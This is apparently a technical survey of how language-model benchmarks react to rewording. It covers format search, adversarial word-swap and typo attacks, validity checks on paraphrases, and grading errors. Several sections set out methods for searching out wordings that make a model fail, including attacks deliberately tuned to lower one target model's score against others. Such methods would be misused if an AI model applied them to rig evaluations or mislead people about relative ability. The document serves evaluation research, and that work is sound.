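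Automatic paraphrasing works at a large scale. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* used it to get five rewordings of each of 53,966 questions. The paraphrasing model refused only 31 questions, typically because of explicit language or sensitive content. However, some rewordings of a question may be identical. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues, 2025) prints five paraphrases of the question stem "Large triplet repeat expansions can be detected by", four of which are the same. An evaluator should remove duplicates before counting wordings, or the repeated phrasing in this example would get four times its intended weight.

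### Searching for the best and worst formats

Drawing formats at random is an inefficient way to find the best and worst ones. Testing 320 formats on 1,000 items each takes 320,000 evaluations, most of them on middling formats. Sclar and colleagues treated the search as a "bandit" problem, in which a gambler must choose among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each format is a machine, and testing it on a small batch of items is a pull of the lever. Their algorithm, FormatSpread, has the following steps.

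1. Draw a set of formats from the grammar, and fix a total budget of evaluations.
2. Give every format the same starting estimate. This is a Beta(α, β) distribution, a curve over possible accuracies from 0 to 1 with mean α/(α + β). FormatSpread sets β = 5 and α = 5x/(1 − x), where x is the accuracy of the benchmark's original format, so that the mean equals x. (It never lets α fall below 1.1.)
3. Draw a random accuracy from each format's curve, pick the format with the highest draw, and test it on a batch of items that it hasn't had yet.
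4. Add the number of correct answers to that format's α and the number of wrong answers to its β.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until half the budget is gone. Spend the other half looking for the worst format in the same way, but pick the lowest draw each time. Keep all the earlier counts.
6. Report the accuracy of the best and worst formats. The difference between them is the spread.

Suppose the original format scores 70%. Every format then starts at Beta(11.7, 5). A format with 17 correct answers on its first 20 items moves to Beta(28.7, 8), with a mean of 78%, and one with 8 correct moves to Beta(19.7, 17), with a mean of 54%. After that, the stronger format will often have the highest draw and get more batches, while the weaker one will rarely be picked until the search for the worst format begins. Because the draws are random, a format with few results is still picked occasionally. Statisticians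 call this method Thompson sampling.

FormatSpread came within 1 accuracy point of the true spread when it had 51,200 evaluations to divide among 320 formats. Dividing them equally came within 4 points, and another bandit method came within 11 points. The algorithm uses only whether each answer was right, so it also works on models offered through a paid API. Running it on GPT-3.5 cost less than $10 per task on average.

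Starting with a decent format and keeping each small change that helps would take even less compute, but it is unlikely to work well because one improvement gives almost no information about where to look next. Sclar and colleagues tested this by making two small changes in a row and checking how often accuracy rose both times or fell both times. It did so in 32% to 34% of cases, and chance would give 33%.

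Some formats score highest partly by luck, so when Sclar and colleagues compared search methods, they recalculated the chosen formats' accuracy on all the data.

### Adversarial search, one item at a time

FormatSpread looks for one format that is bad for a whole test. Adversarial search usually looks for a separate bad wording of each item. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, found that published attacks were hard to compare, partly because papers left out small details. They rebuilt 16 of them in one open-source program, each from the same four parts:

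- a goal, which defines success, such as any answer other than the correct one;
- a transformation, which proposes changes, such as swapping a word for a synonym;
- constraints, which reject unacceptable changes, for example those that alter the grammar or stray too far from the original meaning;
- a search method, which decides which changes to try and which to keep.

The transformation and the constraints together determine which wordings are possible. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) calls this set the search space and separates it from the search algorithm. The algorithm only affects which of the possible wordings get tried. Laboratories that use the same algorithm with different constraints are therefore running different tests.

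In a published example, the attack changed "Perfect performance by the actor" to "Spotless performance by the actor". A classifier built on BERT, an early language model, rated the original positive with 99% confidence and the new version negative with 100% confidence.

The same loop can run on the multiple-choice version of the pencil item. The goal is for the model to give the highest probability to an option other than 69. The transformation replaces words with synonyms, and the constraints keep numbers and names unchanged and reject any synonym whose meaning is too different. The probabilities in this example are invented.

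At the start, the model gives 69 a probability of 0.82. The search method first deletes each of the 12 content words in turn to see which ones matter most. Deleting "gives" lowers the probability most, followed by "keep" and "buys". For "gives", the transformation proposes "hands", "donates" and "yields", and the constraints reject "yields". The model's probability for 69 is 0.74 with "hands" and 0.63 with "donates", so the search keeps "donates". Replacing "keep" with "retain" lowers it to 0.44, which is still the highest of the four. Replacing "buys" with "purchases" lowers it to 0.36, and the wrong answer 99 now has 0.41. The search stops with this wording:

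A shop sells pencils in boxes of 12. Mara purchases 7 boxes and donates 15 of the pencils to her class. How many of the pencils does she retain?

This took 17 queries: one for the original, 12 for the deletions and four for the synonyms that passed the constraints. The new wording preserves the meaning, but it only narrowly changes the model's answer. At a temperature of 1, the model would still choose 69 about 36% of the time, so the evaluator should run the wording again before recording a failure. The search also stopped at the first wording that worked, so a worse one may exist.

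The loop relied on the model's probabilities. Without them, the evaluator learns from trying "donates" only that the model still answers correctly. The evaluator could estimate each probability by running each text 20 times, but that would take 340 queries instead of 17, and each estimate would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The same difficulty arises with models that write out long reasoning before they answer.

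*PromptRobust* was an early attempt to apply these attacks to language models that follow instructions and is now mainly of historical interest. Zhu and colleagues altered the instruction rather than the items, so each altered instruction applied to every item in a data set. They adapted seven attacks, which introduced typos, swapped words, added irrelevant text or imitated the phrasing of other languages. They made 4,788 adversarial prompts, covering 8 tasks and 13 data sets.

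They measured relative drops, so a fall from 80% to 60% counts as 25%. The two word-swapping attacks caused average drops of 31% and 33%, the two typo attacks 17% and 21%, and the two that appended irrelevant text 11% and 12%. Drops varied even more by model:

| Model | Average relative drop |
|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 69% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 51% |
| ChatGPT | 18% |
| Flan-T5-large | 13% |
| UL2 | 8% |
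| GPT-4 | 8% |

The figure for GPT-4 isn't comparable with the others. A direct search on it was too expensive, so Zhu and colleagues gave it the prompts they had made against ChatGPT. They also started with the three best of ten prompts of each type. Prompts chosen for high scores tend to do somewhat worse when anything changes, which may explain some of the drops.

### Wordings tuned against one model

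Searching for wordings that one model fails produces a test that is unfair to that model when it is compared with others. Suppose models A and B are equally able, and each has an independent 90% chance of answering any given wording correctly. An evaluator tries ten wordings of each item on A and keeps one that A fails, if there is one. A then scores 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, on the resulting test, while B scores 90%.

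Dubrovsky and colleagues studied how far someone could deliberately push this. They used the 285-item development set of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and three open models of similar size: Mistral-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each run had one model as the target and the other two as references. They called an attack selective if it lowered the target's accuracy by over 0.10 (10 percentage points) more than it lowered the references' accuracy. After screening many attacks from *TextAttack*, they chose the two that looked most selective: BAE, which replaces words, and DeepWordBug, which alters characters.

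They ran each attack in its standard form and then with the added constraint that a wording was accepted only if the target got it wrong and both references got it right. The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points.

| Target and attack | Target, standard | References, standard | Target, with constraint | References, with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, BAE | −12 | Qwen −6, Llama −5 | −13 | Qwen 0, Llama +2 |
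| Mistral, DeepWordBug | −12 | Qwen −2, Llama −4 | −12 | Qwen +1, Llama 0 |
| Qwen, BAE | −22 | Mistral −8, Llama −9 | −27 | Mistral −8, Llama not comparable |
| Qwen, DeepWordBug | −15 | Mistral −4, Llama −5 | not comparable | not comparable |
| Llama, BAE | −16 | Mistral −6, Qwen −5 | not comparable | not comparable |
| Llama, DeepWordBug | −8 | Mistral −1, Qwen 0 | −6 | Mistral 0, Qwen +1 |

The values in the cells marked "not comparable" come from a subset of college chemistry questions, but the paper subtracts them from baselines for all 285 items. Without those cells, the evidence for the constraint is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The constraint clearly made the attacks on Mistral more selective, but it didn't help DeepWordBug against Llama.

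The standard attacks, however, were more selective than the paper's text implies. According to the text, the typical difference between target and references is no more than about 5 points, but every difference in the table's standard columns is at least 6. BAE against Qwen passed the 10-point threshold for both references with no added constraint. This standard attack on one model also changed which model scored highest. Qwen led before the attack with 74%, ahead of Llama (69%) and Mistral (59%), but afterwards Llama led with 60%, ahead of Qwen (52%) and Mistral (51%).

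The constraint selects wordings that the reference models get right, so their stable scores under it are partly a result of that selection and don't predict how a fourth model would do. All the models had to answer with a single letter and no working, so the results may not carry over to models that reason at length before answering.

Ordinary paraphrases, without odd word substitutions, can also lower one model's accuracy more than others'. In another experiment, the team had a language model write paraphrases and kept those that made a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B, do worse without changing the other models' answers. These lowered Qwen's accuracy by 6 points, but also lowered Mistral's by 4 and Llama's by 5. The team then trained the paraphrasing model for two rounds on its own successes and failures, after which Qwen lost 9 points, Mistral 1 and Llama 4. A benchmark could therefore be biased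 against one model without its wording looking strange to a reader.

There are three remedies, each with a drawback. The first is to search against a panel of models and keep only wordings that several of them fail. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026) takes this approach, using a language model to examine why some panel members still solve a problem and recommend the single edit most likely to make them all fail. That model also flags cases where the panel members rely on the core of the task, which no rewording should remove. The drawback is that a panel search finds fewer wordings. If three models each fail 10% of wordings independently, all three fail only one wording in a thousand, and ten tries per item would find one for about 1% of items. The wordings that a whole panel fails are therefore mostly hard for some shared reason, often because the rewording is defective.

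Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found that problem when filtering test items rather than rewording them. They used 18 models, one at a time, to remove the easy items from standard tests. Filtering with stronger models produced harder tests, but also left more items whose answers human annotators had disagreed about. They suggested combining several models to make the filtering fairer, but warned that this wouldn't solve the problem of disputed items.

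Another remedy is to search for wordings using some models and compare only other models. This is fair to the models being compared as long as none is closely related to those used in the search. Phang and colleagues found that nearly every model fell several places in the ranking when a version of the same pretrained model was used for the filtering. The comparison should therefore exclude whole model families, not just the individual models used in the search. The drawback is that many wordings will have no effect on the models being compared. In *PromptRobust*, prompts from the stronger word-swapping attack on ChatGPT lowered Flan-T5-large's performance by only 5% and UL2's by 8%.

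The evaluator can also run a separate search for each model, as a fair comparison of worst cases requires. Each search needs the same budget and an equally capable prompt generator. *SelfPrompt* (Pei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) had each model write the adversarial prompts for its own test. The model received a statement such as "Alan Turing works in the field of logic" and had to reword it so that it kept its meaning but would mislead the model into misclassifying it. In one condition, accuracy fell by 1.9 points for Gemma2-2B and by 3.3 points for the larger Gemma2-9B. The larger model may be more easily misled, or it may just be better at writing misleading sentences. The team filtered the sentences for fluency and similarity of meaning, but that doesn't make them equally difficult. Using the same outside generator for every model avoids this problem.

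None of this is necessary for most comparisons of general ability, because drawing wordings at random from a stated population already treats the models alike. If the aim is a shared set of hard wordings, the safest option seems to be searching for them on model families left out of the comparison.

### When one model writes all the paraphrases

An outside generator can introduce its own bias. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) defined five rewriting strategies, ranging from thorough paraphrase to typos, but used a single model, Gemini-2.5-flash, to produce all the rewrites. If models perform better on prompts worded by themselves or by related models, such a set favors one developer's models. Even if they don't, the rewrites all share one model's style, and the evaluator can't separate the average effect of that style from ability.

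The evidence on whether models do better on tests they wrote themselves is mixed. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025), models wrote the source texts for translation tests and tended to rank better on their own tests. Each model's texts were also more similar to each other, even on unrelated topics, than to other models' texts. *Silencer* (2025) also found self-bias in generated benchmarks and traced it to several causes.

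However, *DevBench* (2026), a programming benchmark written by three models from different companies, found no significant advantage for models from the generator's family. Model rankings based on each generator's items also correlated at 0.91 or higher. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) reported that none of four model families came first on its own test. This is weaker evidence, because a family could gain several points on its own test and still come second.

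In all four studies, models wrote whole test items. A model that rewords an existing item has less control over the content but still has plenty over the style, so these results are only an indirect guide to rewording.

An evaluator can measure the bias by generating paraphrases with two models and testing both models on both sets. Suppose model G scores 80% on its own paraphrases and 77% on model H's, while H scores 75% on G's and 76% on its own. G leads by 5 points on its own paraphrases but by only 1 point on H's. The 4-point difference is the two models' combined advantage from being tested on their own paraphrases, and a study that used only G's paraphrases would have overstated G's lead.

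*Say It Another Way* (2025) used ChatGPT and DeepSeek as generators and excluded both from the models it tested. It also found that asking the generators for specific types of change revealed sensitivities that didn't show up with unrestricted paraphrases. This is another reason to set the family shares in advance instead of leaving them to the generator.

### Settings that a standard must fix

Two laboratories can reproduce each other's prompt sets only if they agree on the following settings. The values given are examples for an adversarial search, not recommendations.

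| Setting | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Seed items | 500 items drawn at random, including those the model gets wrong in the original wording |
| Generator and version | Two named models from different developers, with exact versions, temperature and the full paraphrasing instruction |
| Family shares | 60% item paraphrases, 25% instruction wordings, 15% layouts |
| Constraints | Numbers and names unchanged; a stated similarity threshold; a human check |
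| Search budget | 20 distinct candidates per item, 10 runs of each |
| Stopping rule | Try all 20, then run the worst one 20 more times and report only those runs |
| Access to the model | Final answers only, for every model |

This plan takes 220 runs per item, or 110,000 per model.

Many attacks use only seed items that the model already answers correctly. The model's score on those items starts at 100% and can only fall, so it isn't comparable with a score on the whole test.

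Constraints need exact definitions, since similar descriptions can refer to opposite rules. *SelfPrompt* and *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) both filter adversarial prompts by perplexity (a text's improbability under a model). *SelfPrompt* keeps the more fluent sentences. Its fluency threshold of 0.69 works out to a perplexity below about 74, and its fidelity threshold of 0.60 to a cosine similarity (a standard measure of closeness in meaning, at most 1) above about 0.90. Zheng and colleagues rank prompts by how much the change raised their perplexity and keep the top 20%, the least natural ones. They also delete words and whole parts of a prompt, so some of their changes remove information that the task needs.

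Even simple changes vary between implementations. "Add typos" could mean swapping neighboring letters or deleting them, in one word or in ten. *perturber* (2026) gives small differences like these as one reason robustness studies are hard to compare, and it offers a common catalog of 68 named, precisely defined changes. Researchers who use the catalog can cite a change by name and software version.

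The search for adversarial wordings has to have the same access to probabilities for every model in a comparison. Each candidate's probabilities help guide the search, whereas a search that uses only final answers is mostly trial and error. If probabilities were available for only one of two models, that model would probably look less robust after 20 candidates each, simply because the search had more information to work with.

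## Checking that a rewording leaves the task unchanged

A model's failure on a reworded question is evidence about the model only if the task is still the same. Paraphrasing models drop details, synonym searches choose words that don't quite fit, and typos garble key terms. Adversarial search is especially likely to turn up such defects, because breaking the question is an easy way to get a wrong answer. The evaluator therefore needs a definition of "the same task" and a way to enforce it.

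### Four criteria

A meaning-preserving rewording, by definition, keeps the same correct answer and the information needed to reach it. Evaluators often also want the new wording to be no harder for a person to understand and to be something somebody might plausibly write. The item about Mara's pencils, whose answer is 69, shows that a rewording can meet some of these criteria and fail others.

| Rewording | Same answer | Same information | No harder for a person | Natural |
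|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara buys 6 boxes instead of 7 and gives away 3 pencils instead of 15 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mara buys 7 boxes and gives pencils to the 15 children in her class | No (unanswerable) | No | No | Yes |
| How many of the pencils that the 7 boxes that Mara bought contained, at 12 a box, does she keep after giving her class 15? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The original with a typo in every third word | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
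| The original between two rows of number signs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A rewording can also keep the meaning but change the correct answer. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, give the example of classifying a passage as Modern or Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but may change the correct classification.

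The first two criteria are essential, because without them the answer key may be wrong. Whether the other two matter depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. An evaluator who wants mean accuracy in ordinary use should give unnatural wordings little or no weight, while one who wants to rule out a dangerous ability can ignore naturalness. Difficulty matters when the claim is that the wording is hard for the model in particular, rather than for any reader.

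### What each check misses

The easiest checks to run are fixed rules. A program can reject any candidate that changes a number or name, or that alters too many words. *Brittlebench* also stops its typo generator from changing equations. Such rules catch careless edits but miss changes of logic. If a rewording says Mara "gives all but 15 of the pencils to her class", every number and name stays the same, but the answer changes from 69 to 15. Strict rules also reject good rewordings, such as "seven boxes" for "7 boxes".

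Another common filter is embedding similarity, the closeness of two texts according to an embedding model. In *SECA*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025) show that high similarity doesn't guarantee the same meaning. Asking for p in "24 = 2p" is very similar to asking for it in "24 = 3p", but the answers are 12 and 8. The average similarity of 0.962 between original and altered questions in *Brittlebench* is therefore weak evidence that the questions kept their meaning. Thresholds also don't carry over between embedding models. Morris and colleagues had to require a similarity of 0.98 between sentences before people generally agreed that the meaning was intact, whereas a later study with a newer embedding model used 0.825.

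Dubrovsky and colleagues constrained similarity and grammar in their attacks on particular models. They acknowledge that replacing words "can subtly alter meaning", so some of the accuracy drops they measured may come from changes in the questions' meaning.

A stricter test is whether each text entails the other, meaning that if one is true, the other must be too. "Mara buys 7 boxes" entails "Mara buys some boxes", but not the reverse, so testing both directions exposes the lost detail. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, define equivalence this way and use a language model to judge it. Some of their searches generate thousands of candidates, so running the test at every step would take too much computation. In those searches, they use embedding similarity along the way and apply the entailment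 test to the final wordings. Entailment is hard to apply to questions, which aren't true or false, and it doesn't measure difficulty or naturalness.

A judging model can check a longer list of conditions. The judge that Liang and colleagues use in *SECA* accepts a rewording only if it and the original question entail each other, and if the rewording adds nothing, omits nothing essential, means the same and has the same correct answer. The judge also receives the answer to the original question, which makes its job easier. To save money, they send it only candidates that make a chosen wrong answer more likely than the best wording so far does. These candidates are probably also the most likely to be defective, so a judge's accuracy on ordinary paraphrases is a poor guide to its accuracy here.

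*SPARTA* (Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) measured how often judging models misjudge paraphrases produced by attacks. The attacked models mark the part of a picture that a query describes. The team labelled 310 pairs of queries by hand and compared the labels with the verdicts of two judging models under various instructions and filters. Only 48% to 80% of the paraphrases the judges accepted were valid, depending on the setup. The setup with the best overall balance accepted 85% of the valid paraphrases, but a third of all the paraphrases it accepted were invalid.

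Many of the judges' mistakes involved paraphrases that read like riddles. One replaced "the youngest person" with whoever would stand nearest the front if everybody lined up in order of birth. Zinkovich and colleagues cite this as an example of wordiness, but its worse fault is that it describes the oldest person. For the judge they adopted, adding a similarity threshold and a rule about capital letters and final punctuation raised the share of accepted paraphrases that were valid from 53% to 67%.

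The evaluator can also have someone who hasn't seen the original solve the reworded item, then compare their answer with the answer key. This would expose "all but 15". *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) used a similar check on 690 factual claims rewritten with 23 persuasion techniques. A claim passed if the annotator's verdict on it matched the original label. The study dropped every technique with a pass rate of 80% or less, but about 10% of the claims rewritten with the remaining 15 techniques still failed.

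Solving the reworded item from scratch misses changes to the task that happen to leave the answer the same, such as a change to 6 boxes and 3 pencils. On multiple-choice items, a solver may also guess correctly despite a missing detail. When the solver is a language model, a correct answer is fairly good evidence that the item is sound, but a wrong answer could mean either that the item is flawed or that the wording misled the solver just as it misled the model under test. In the second case, an evaluator who discards the item loses a real finding.

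Human annotators can catch most of these problems if they are asked the right question. Morris and colleagues recommend asking whether the changes preserve the meaning, because people may call two sentences "similar" when they differ by only a few words, even if those words change the meaning. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), which needed paraphrases in several languages, had native speakers answer separate yes-or-no questions about meaning and naturalness. The instructions listed changes that count as altering the meaning, such as a flipped negation, a changed number, a reversed comparison, or a swapped subject and object. They also told annotators not to reject a paraphrase merely for its style or word order. The study paid $125 to $200 per 200 pairs.

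### What reviewers have found

*Brittlebench* reports the most reassuring result. Its validation concentrated on the four kinds of change most likely to damage a question: typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words. For each pairing of these with one of six benchmarks, GPT-5 judged 100 altered questions and three experts labelled 35. They had to decide whether the change had removed or altered crucial information, so that the original answer was no longer reliably reachable. GPT-5 found 5 failures among 2,400 questions, which means that 99.8% kept the crucial information. In the failures, the program had, for example, split the phrase "greater than" or deleted an "of" that connected two quantities. (The paper's main text describes the model as judging every type of change, but the 2,400 cases cover only these four.)

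The experts may have been stricter than GPT-5. They agreed with it 94% of the time, and since GPT-5 passed almost every question, most of the disagreements were probably questions that the experts rejected. The defect rate would then be closer to 6% than to 0.2%. Defective questions can lower average accuracy by at most their share of the set, so a 0.2% rate is negligible beside the drops of several points that *Brittlebench* reports for word-level changes, but a 6% rate could explain much of a drop that size.

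The team checked its paraphrases separately. GPT-4o wrote them, and three AI experts rated them from 1 to 5. About 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5. About 5% of the sample was deliberately poor paraphrases, which showed whether the raters used the bottom of the scale.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, found much more damage. Two members of the team compared each altered prompt with its original, and a third settled disagreements. A prompt passed if it kept its overall meaning and key information. With typos, 88% of prompts passed at the lowest severity, 77% at the middle one and 63% at the highest. When a program imitated the English of learners with various first languages, 60% to 73% passed. These figures come from only 45 source prompts, and the study used a different typo tool and a broader criterion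 than *Brittlebench*. A model such as GPT-5 may also understand typos that a person can't. Anyone reporting a preservation rate therefore needs to state the criterion, the strength of the changes and who or what judged the prompts.

None of those changes came from a search for failures. Reviews of wordings found through such searches are harsher, although the best-known reviews are now historical. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) applied 14 attack methods to standard language-understanding tasks and concluded that around 90% of the resulting examples were invalid or ambiguous. Its breakdown for five word-level attacks doesn't quite support this. On average, 41% to 64% of examples, depending on the task, were removed because at least one of the three models used in the search still answered correctly, which isn't a defect in the wording. Another 16% to 39% were removed because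 they changed more than 15% of the words.

Five annotators then answered each remaining example, which was kept if at least four of them agreed on the original answer. They rejected about 53% to 71% of the examples that reached them, which is a fairer estimate of the defect rate than 90%.

Morris and colleagues examined two attacks that replaced words with synonyms to fool sentiment classifiers. Raters scored how strongly they agreed that the meaning was intact on a five-point scale. The attacks averaged 3.28 and 2.70, below a proposed minimum of 4. About 38% of the changes also introduced grammatical errors. In one film review, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". *Elephant in the Room* (2020) likewise found that most attacks often produced unnatural language and didn't properly preserve the original label.

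Morris and colleagues then raised one attack's similarity thresholds until people agreed that the meaning was intact, and added a grammar checker. The attack's success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%, depending on the data set, so most of the apparent fragility had come from lax checking. These attacks swapped words one at a time. Current language models write far better paraphrases, but the 2025 results from *SPARTA* show that a search can still produce many invalid paraphrases.

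### Why search magnifies small defect rates

A small defect rate among candidate wordings can become a large one among the failures that a search finds. In this illustration, 1% of candidates are defective, and a defective wording always causes failure. The search tries 50 independent candidates per item. One model fails on 2% of valid wordings, and a more robust one fails on 0.2%.

| | Less sturdy model | Sturdier model |
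|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on valid wordings | 2% | 0.2% |
| Failure rate on all candidates | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Share of failures that are defective | 34% | 83% |
| Items with at least one failure in 50 tries, if no wording were defective | 64% | 9.5% |
| Items with at least one failure in 50 tries, with 1% defective | 78% | 45% |

For the sturdier model, 1% of candidates fail because they are defective and about 0.2% are valid but still fail, so defects account for about five sixths of its failures. It appears to fail on 45% of items instead of 9.5%, and its large advantage over the other model shrinks. The problem gets worse as models improve, because genuine failures become rarer while the defect rate stays the same. In practice, defects may cluster on certain items, such as those with formulas or negations, and would then affect fewer items than the table suggests.

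This may help explain a very poor result in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025). Reviewers examined a sample of the attack's examples by hand and found that 7% kept their meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsensical. The paper attributes this to the way the attack replaced and removed words. However, 96% of the sample targeted a classifier trained to resist attacks, and fewer valid rewordings will fool such a classifier.

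Checking a random sample of candidates won't reveal that most of the sturdier model's failures are on defective wordings. With 500 items and 50 wordings each, there are 25,000 candidates. A random sample of 200 would contain about two defective ones and has a 13% chance of containing none. The evaluator would correctly conclude that about 99% of the wordings were fine. The sturdier model fails on only about 300 candidates, about 250 of them defective, so the evaluator can review all of its failures. At the rates that *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* paid, this would cost $190 to $300, compared with at least $15,600 for reviewing every candidate.

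After the audit, the evaluator can correct the failure rate. If f is the observed failure rate over all candidates, v the share of failures that the audit finds valid, and d the share of all candidates that are defective, then

failure rate on valid wordings = f × v / (1 − d).

For the sturdier model this is 1.2% × 0.165 / 0.99, or 0.2%, which is the true figure. The random sample is useful for estimating d, though a small d barely affects the result. If the evaluator can check only 100 of the 300 failures and finds 17 valid, the 95% confidence interval for v runs from about 11% to 26%, and the corrected failure rate lies between roughly 0.13% and 0.31%.

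The share of items with a failure needs a different correction. An item should count as failed only if at least one of its failures passes the audit. A search that stops at the first failure will undercount these items, because it may stop at a defective wording and miss a valid failure that would have come later. In the example, multiplying 45% by the valid share gives 7.5%, but a full search would find valid failures on 9.4% of items. The search should therefore resume whenever the audit rejects a wording.

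Auditors make mistakes too. If they wrongly accept 10% of the 250 defective wordings, the evaluator will count 75 valid failures instead of 50. The evaluator can estimate this error by planting wordings with known defects, much as *Brittlebench* did with poor paraphrases. Mixing in unlabeled wordings that the model answered correctly also helps, since an auditor who knows that every wording caused a failure may be too ready to find fault. When the evaluator is searching for the best case, the successes need auditing instead. "Mara has 84 pencils" would look like an excellent rewording, but it gives the model half of the solution.

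### Testing whether people find the new wording harder

A rewording can pass the audit and still be harder to understand. The direct way to check is to give both versions to people. Each participant should see only one version of an item, because anyone who has already solved the original will find the rewording easier. If human accuracy falls from 90% to 80% on the reworded items and a model's falls from 90% to 70%, the new wording is harder for people too, so it would be wrong to attribute the model's whole 20-point drop to a weakness that only the model has.

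*Adversarial GLUE* shows how a human baseline can mislead. Wang and colleagues kept only examples on which at least four of five annotators agreed, then calculated human accuracy by comparing one of those annotators with the majority, which guarantees an expected score of at least 80%. Human accuracy on these examples averaged 85% to 92%, depending on the task, while qualified annotators averaged 80% to 89% on the original items. Because of how the examples were selected and scored, these figures don't show whether the attacks made the items harder for people. A fair baseline needs participants who played no part in choosing the examples.

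Having people answer both versions is affordable for everyday language. Wang and colleagues paid crowd workers $0.40 to $1.00 per batch of 20 practice items. Expert material is far more expensive. Suppose five specialists answer each version of 100 graduate-level science questions, at half an hour per answer and $100 an hour. The 1,000 answers would cost $50,000. If human accuracy were around 65%, the difference between versions would still have a standard error of about 3 points, so the study could easily miss a 5-point drop in accuracy. On problems that hardly any specialist can solve, human accuracy is near zero for both versions, so comparing them can't show whether the rewording made the problems harder.

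A cheaper option for expert material is to have specialists read the reworded question and restate what it asks, without solving it. The evaluator can record how long this takes and how often they misstate the question. Liu and colleagues used a simpler measure, a three-point rating of how easy each prompt was to understand, separate from their judgments of meaning. Neither method can detect a wording that reads easily but steers people toward a wrong solution. A full human baseline may still be affordable if the evaluator limits it to the failures that survive the audit and a matched set of originals.

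## Scoring answers without creating false sensitivity

Even when a rewording leaves the task unchanged, a failing mark can come from the grader instead of the model. New wordings change the form of answers ("69", "B", "She keeps 69 pencils"), and a grader that accepts only some forms will record a drop in accuracy that never happened. Suppose a model answers a share p of items correctly, and the grader rejects a share m of the correct answers and accepts a share f of the wrong ones. The measured accuracy is then

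p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f.

Suppose the model's true accuracy, p, is 80% with each of two wordings, and the grader never accepts a wrong answer (f = 0). If the grader rejects 2.5% of the correct answers to the first wording and 30% of those to the second, the model scores 78% and 56%, and looks sensitive to wording. If the grader rejected 10% with both wordings, the model would score 72% on each. Those scores would also be too low, but they would show no false sensitivity. The evaluator therefore mainly needs to know whether the grader's error rates, m and f, differ between wordings.

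### Three ways to reject a correct answer

In the multiple-choice version of the item about Mara's pencils, option B is 69. One wording includes an instruction to think step by step, and the model responds: "Seven boxes of 12 make 84 pencils. Taking away 15 leaves 69, so the correct option is B." Any human marker would accept this answer, but three common automatic scoring methods can reject it.

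One way to score answers is pattern matching, in which a fixed rule looks for the answer in the text. If the rule requires the response or its last line to begin with the right letter, it marks a correct response wrong when neither does. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found this defect in their own software. They tested five small open models on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Average accuracy was 80% over four wordings that didn't ask for reasoning and 14% with one that did, which is worse than guessing. They then applied other rules to the same stored answers. Searching backwards for a letter standing alone gave 47% to 71%, depending on the model, and searching for phrases such as "the correct answer is" gave 71% to 85%. The original rule therefore caused nearly all of the drop, but the size of the remaining drop depends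 on which rule replaces it.

Looser rules can also give credit for wrong answers. According to *ABCD* (2026), the scoring code for MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test, falls back on a standalone capital letter from A to J when its main rule finds nothing. Because "A" and "I" are English words, this fallback can take an answer from ordinary prose. The same paper's main rule worked on over 95% of outputs for most models but only 70% to 80% for two DeepSeek models, largely because of formatting such as missing spaces. Scoring rules can also misread numbers, especially when the rewordings include translations. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a rule that treats every full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it, which would turn the German "1.000" (a thousand) into 1.

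A second method compares the probabilities of the answer letters. Before the model writes anything, the evaluator checks how likely A, B, C and D each are as the next fragment of text and records the most likely. If the prompt asks the model to think step by step, the model might give 97% to openings such as "Seven" or "The", 1.5% to A and 0.9% to B. The evaluator would then record A, even though the model would have reached B if allowed to write. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that, for models trained to follow instructions, these first-fragment probabilities heavily misrepresented the written answers and were more sensitive to prompt format than those answers were. The method made more sense for early models such as GPT-3, which followed instructions too poorly for their text to be interpretable (*Look at the Text*, 2024).

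The third method lets the model write a single token (one fragment of text) and compares it with the key. Here the output is "Seven", and no better scoring rule can recover the answer because the model wrote nothing more. An evaluator with access to the probabilities can detect the problem in advance by adding up the probabilities of all the valid letters. *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) calls this total the answer mass and sets a threshold of 99%. In the example the total is about 3%, so the letter probabilities carry almost no information about what the model was going to answer.

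Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, measured how much pattern matching distorts comparisons between models. They ran 36 open models on 15 tasks and asked them to end each response with "Final answer:" followed by the answer. For reference marks, they used a language model that agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time. They separated parsing failures, where the pattern-matching rule finds no answer, from matching errors, where it finds an answer but misjudges it. The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points.

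| Model and type of task | Parsing failures | Matching errors | Average change in rank among 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B, mathematics | −29.0 | −1.4 | Down 13 |
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | −0.5 | −23.3 | Down 18 |
| Gemma-3 27B, finding answers in a passage | 0.0 | −28.7 | Down 2 |
| Gemma-3 4B, multiple choice | −0.2 | +0.5 | Up 6 |

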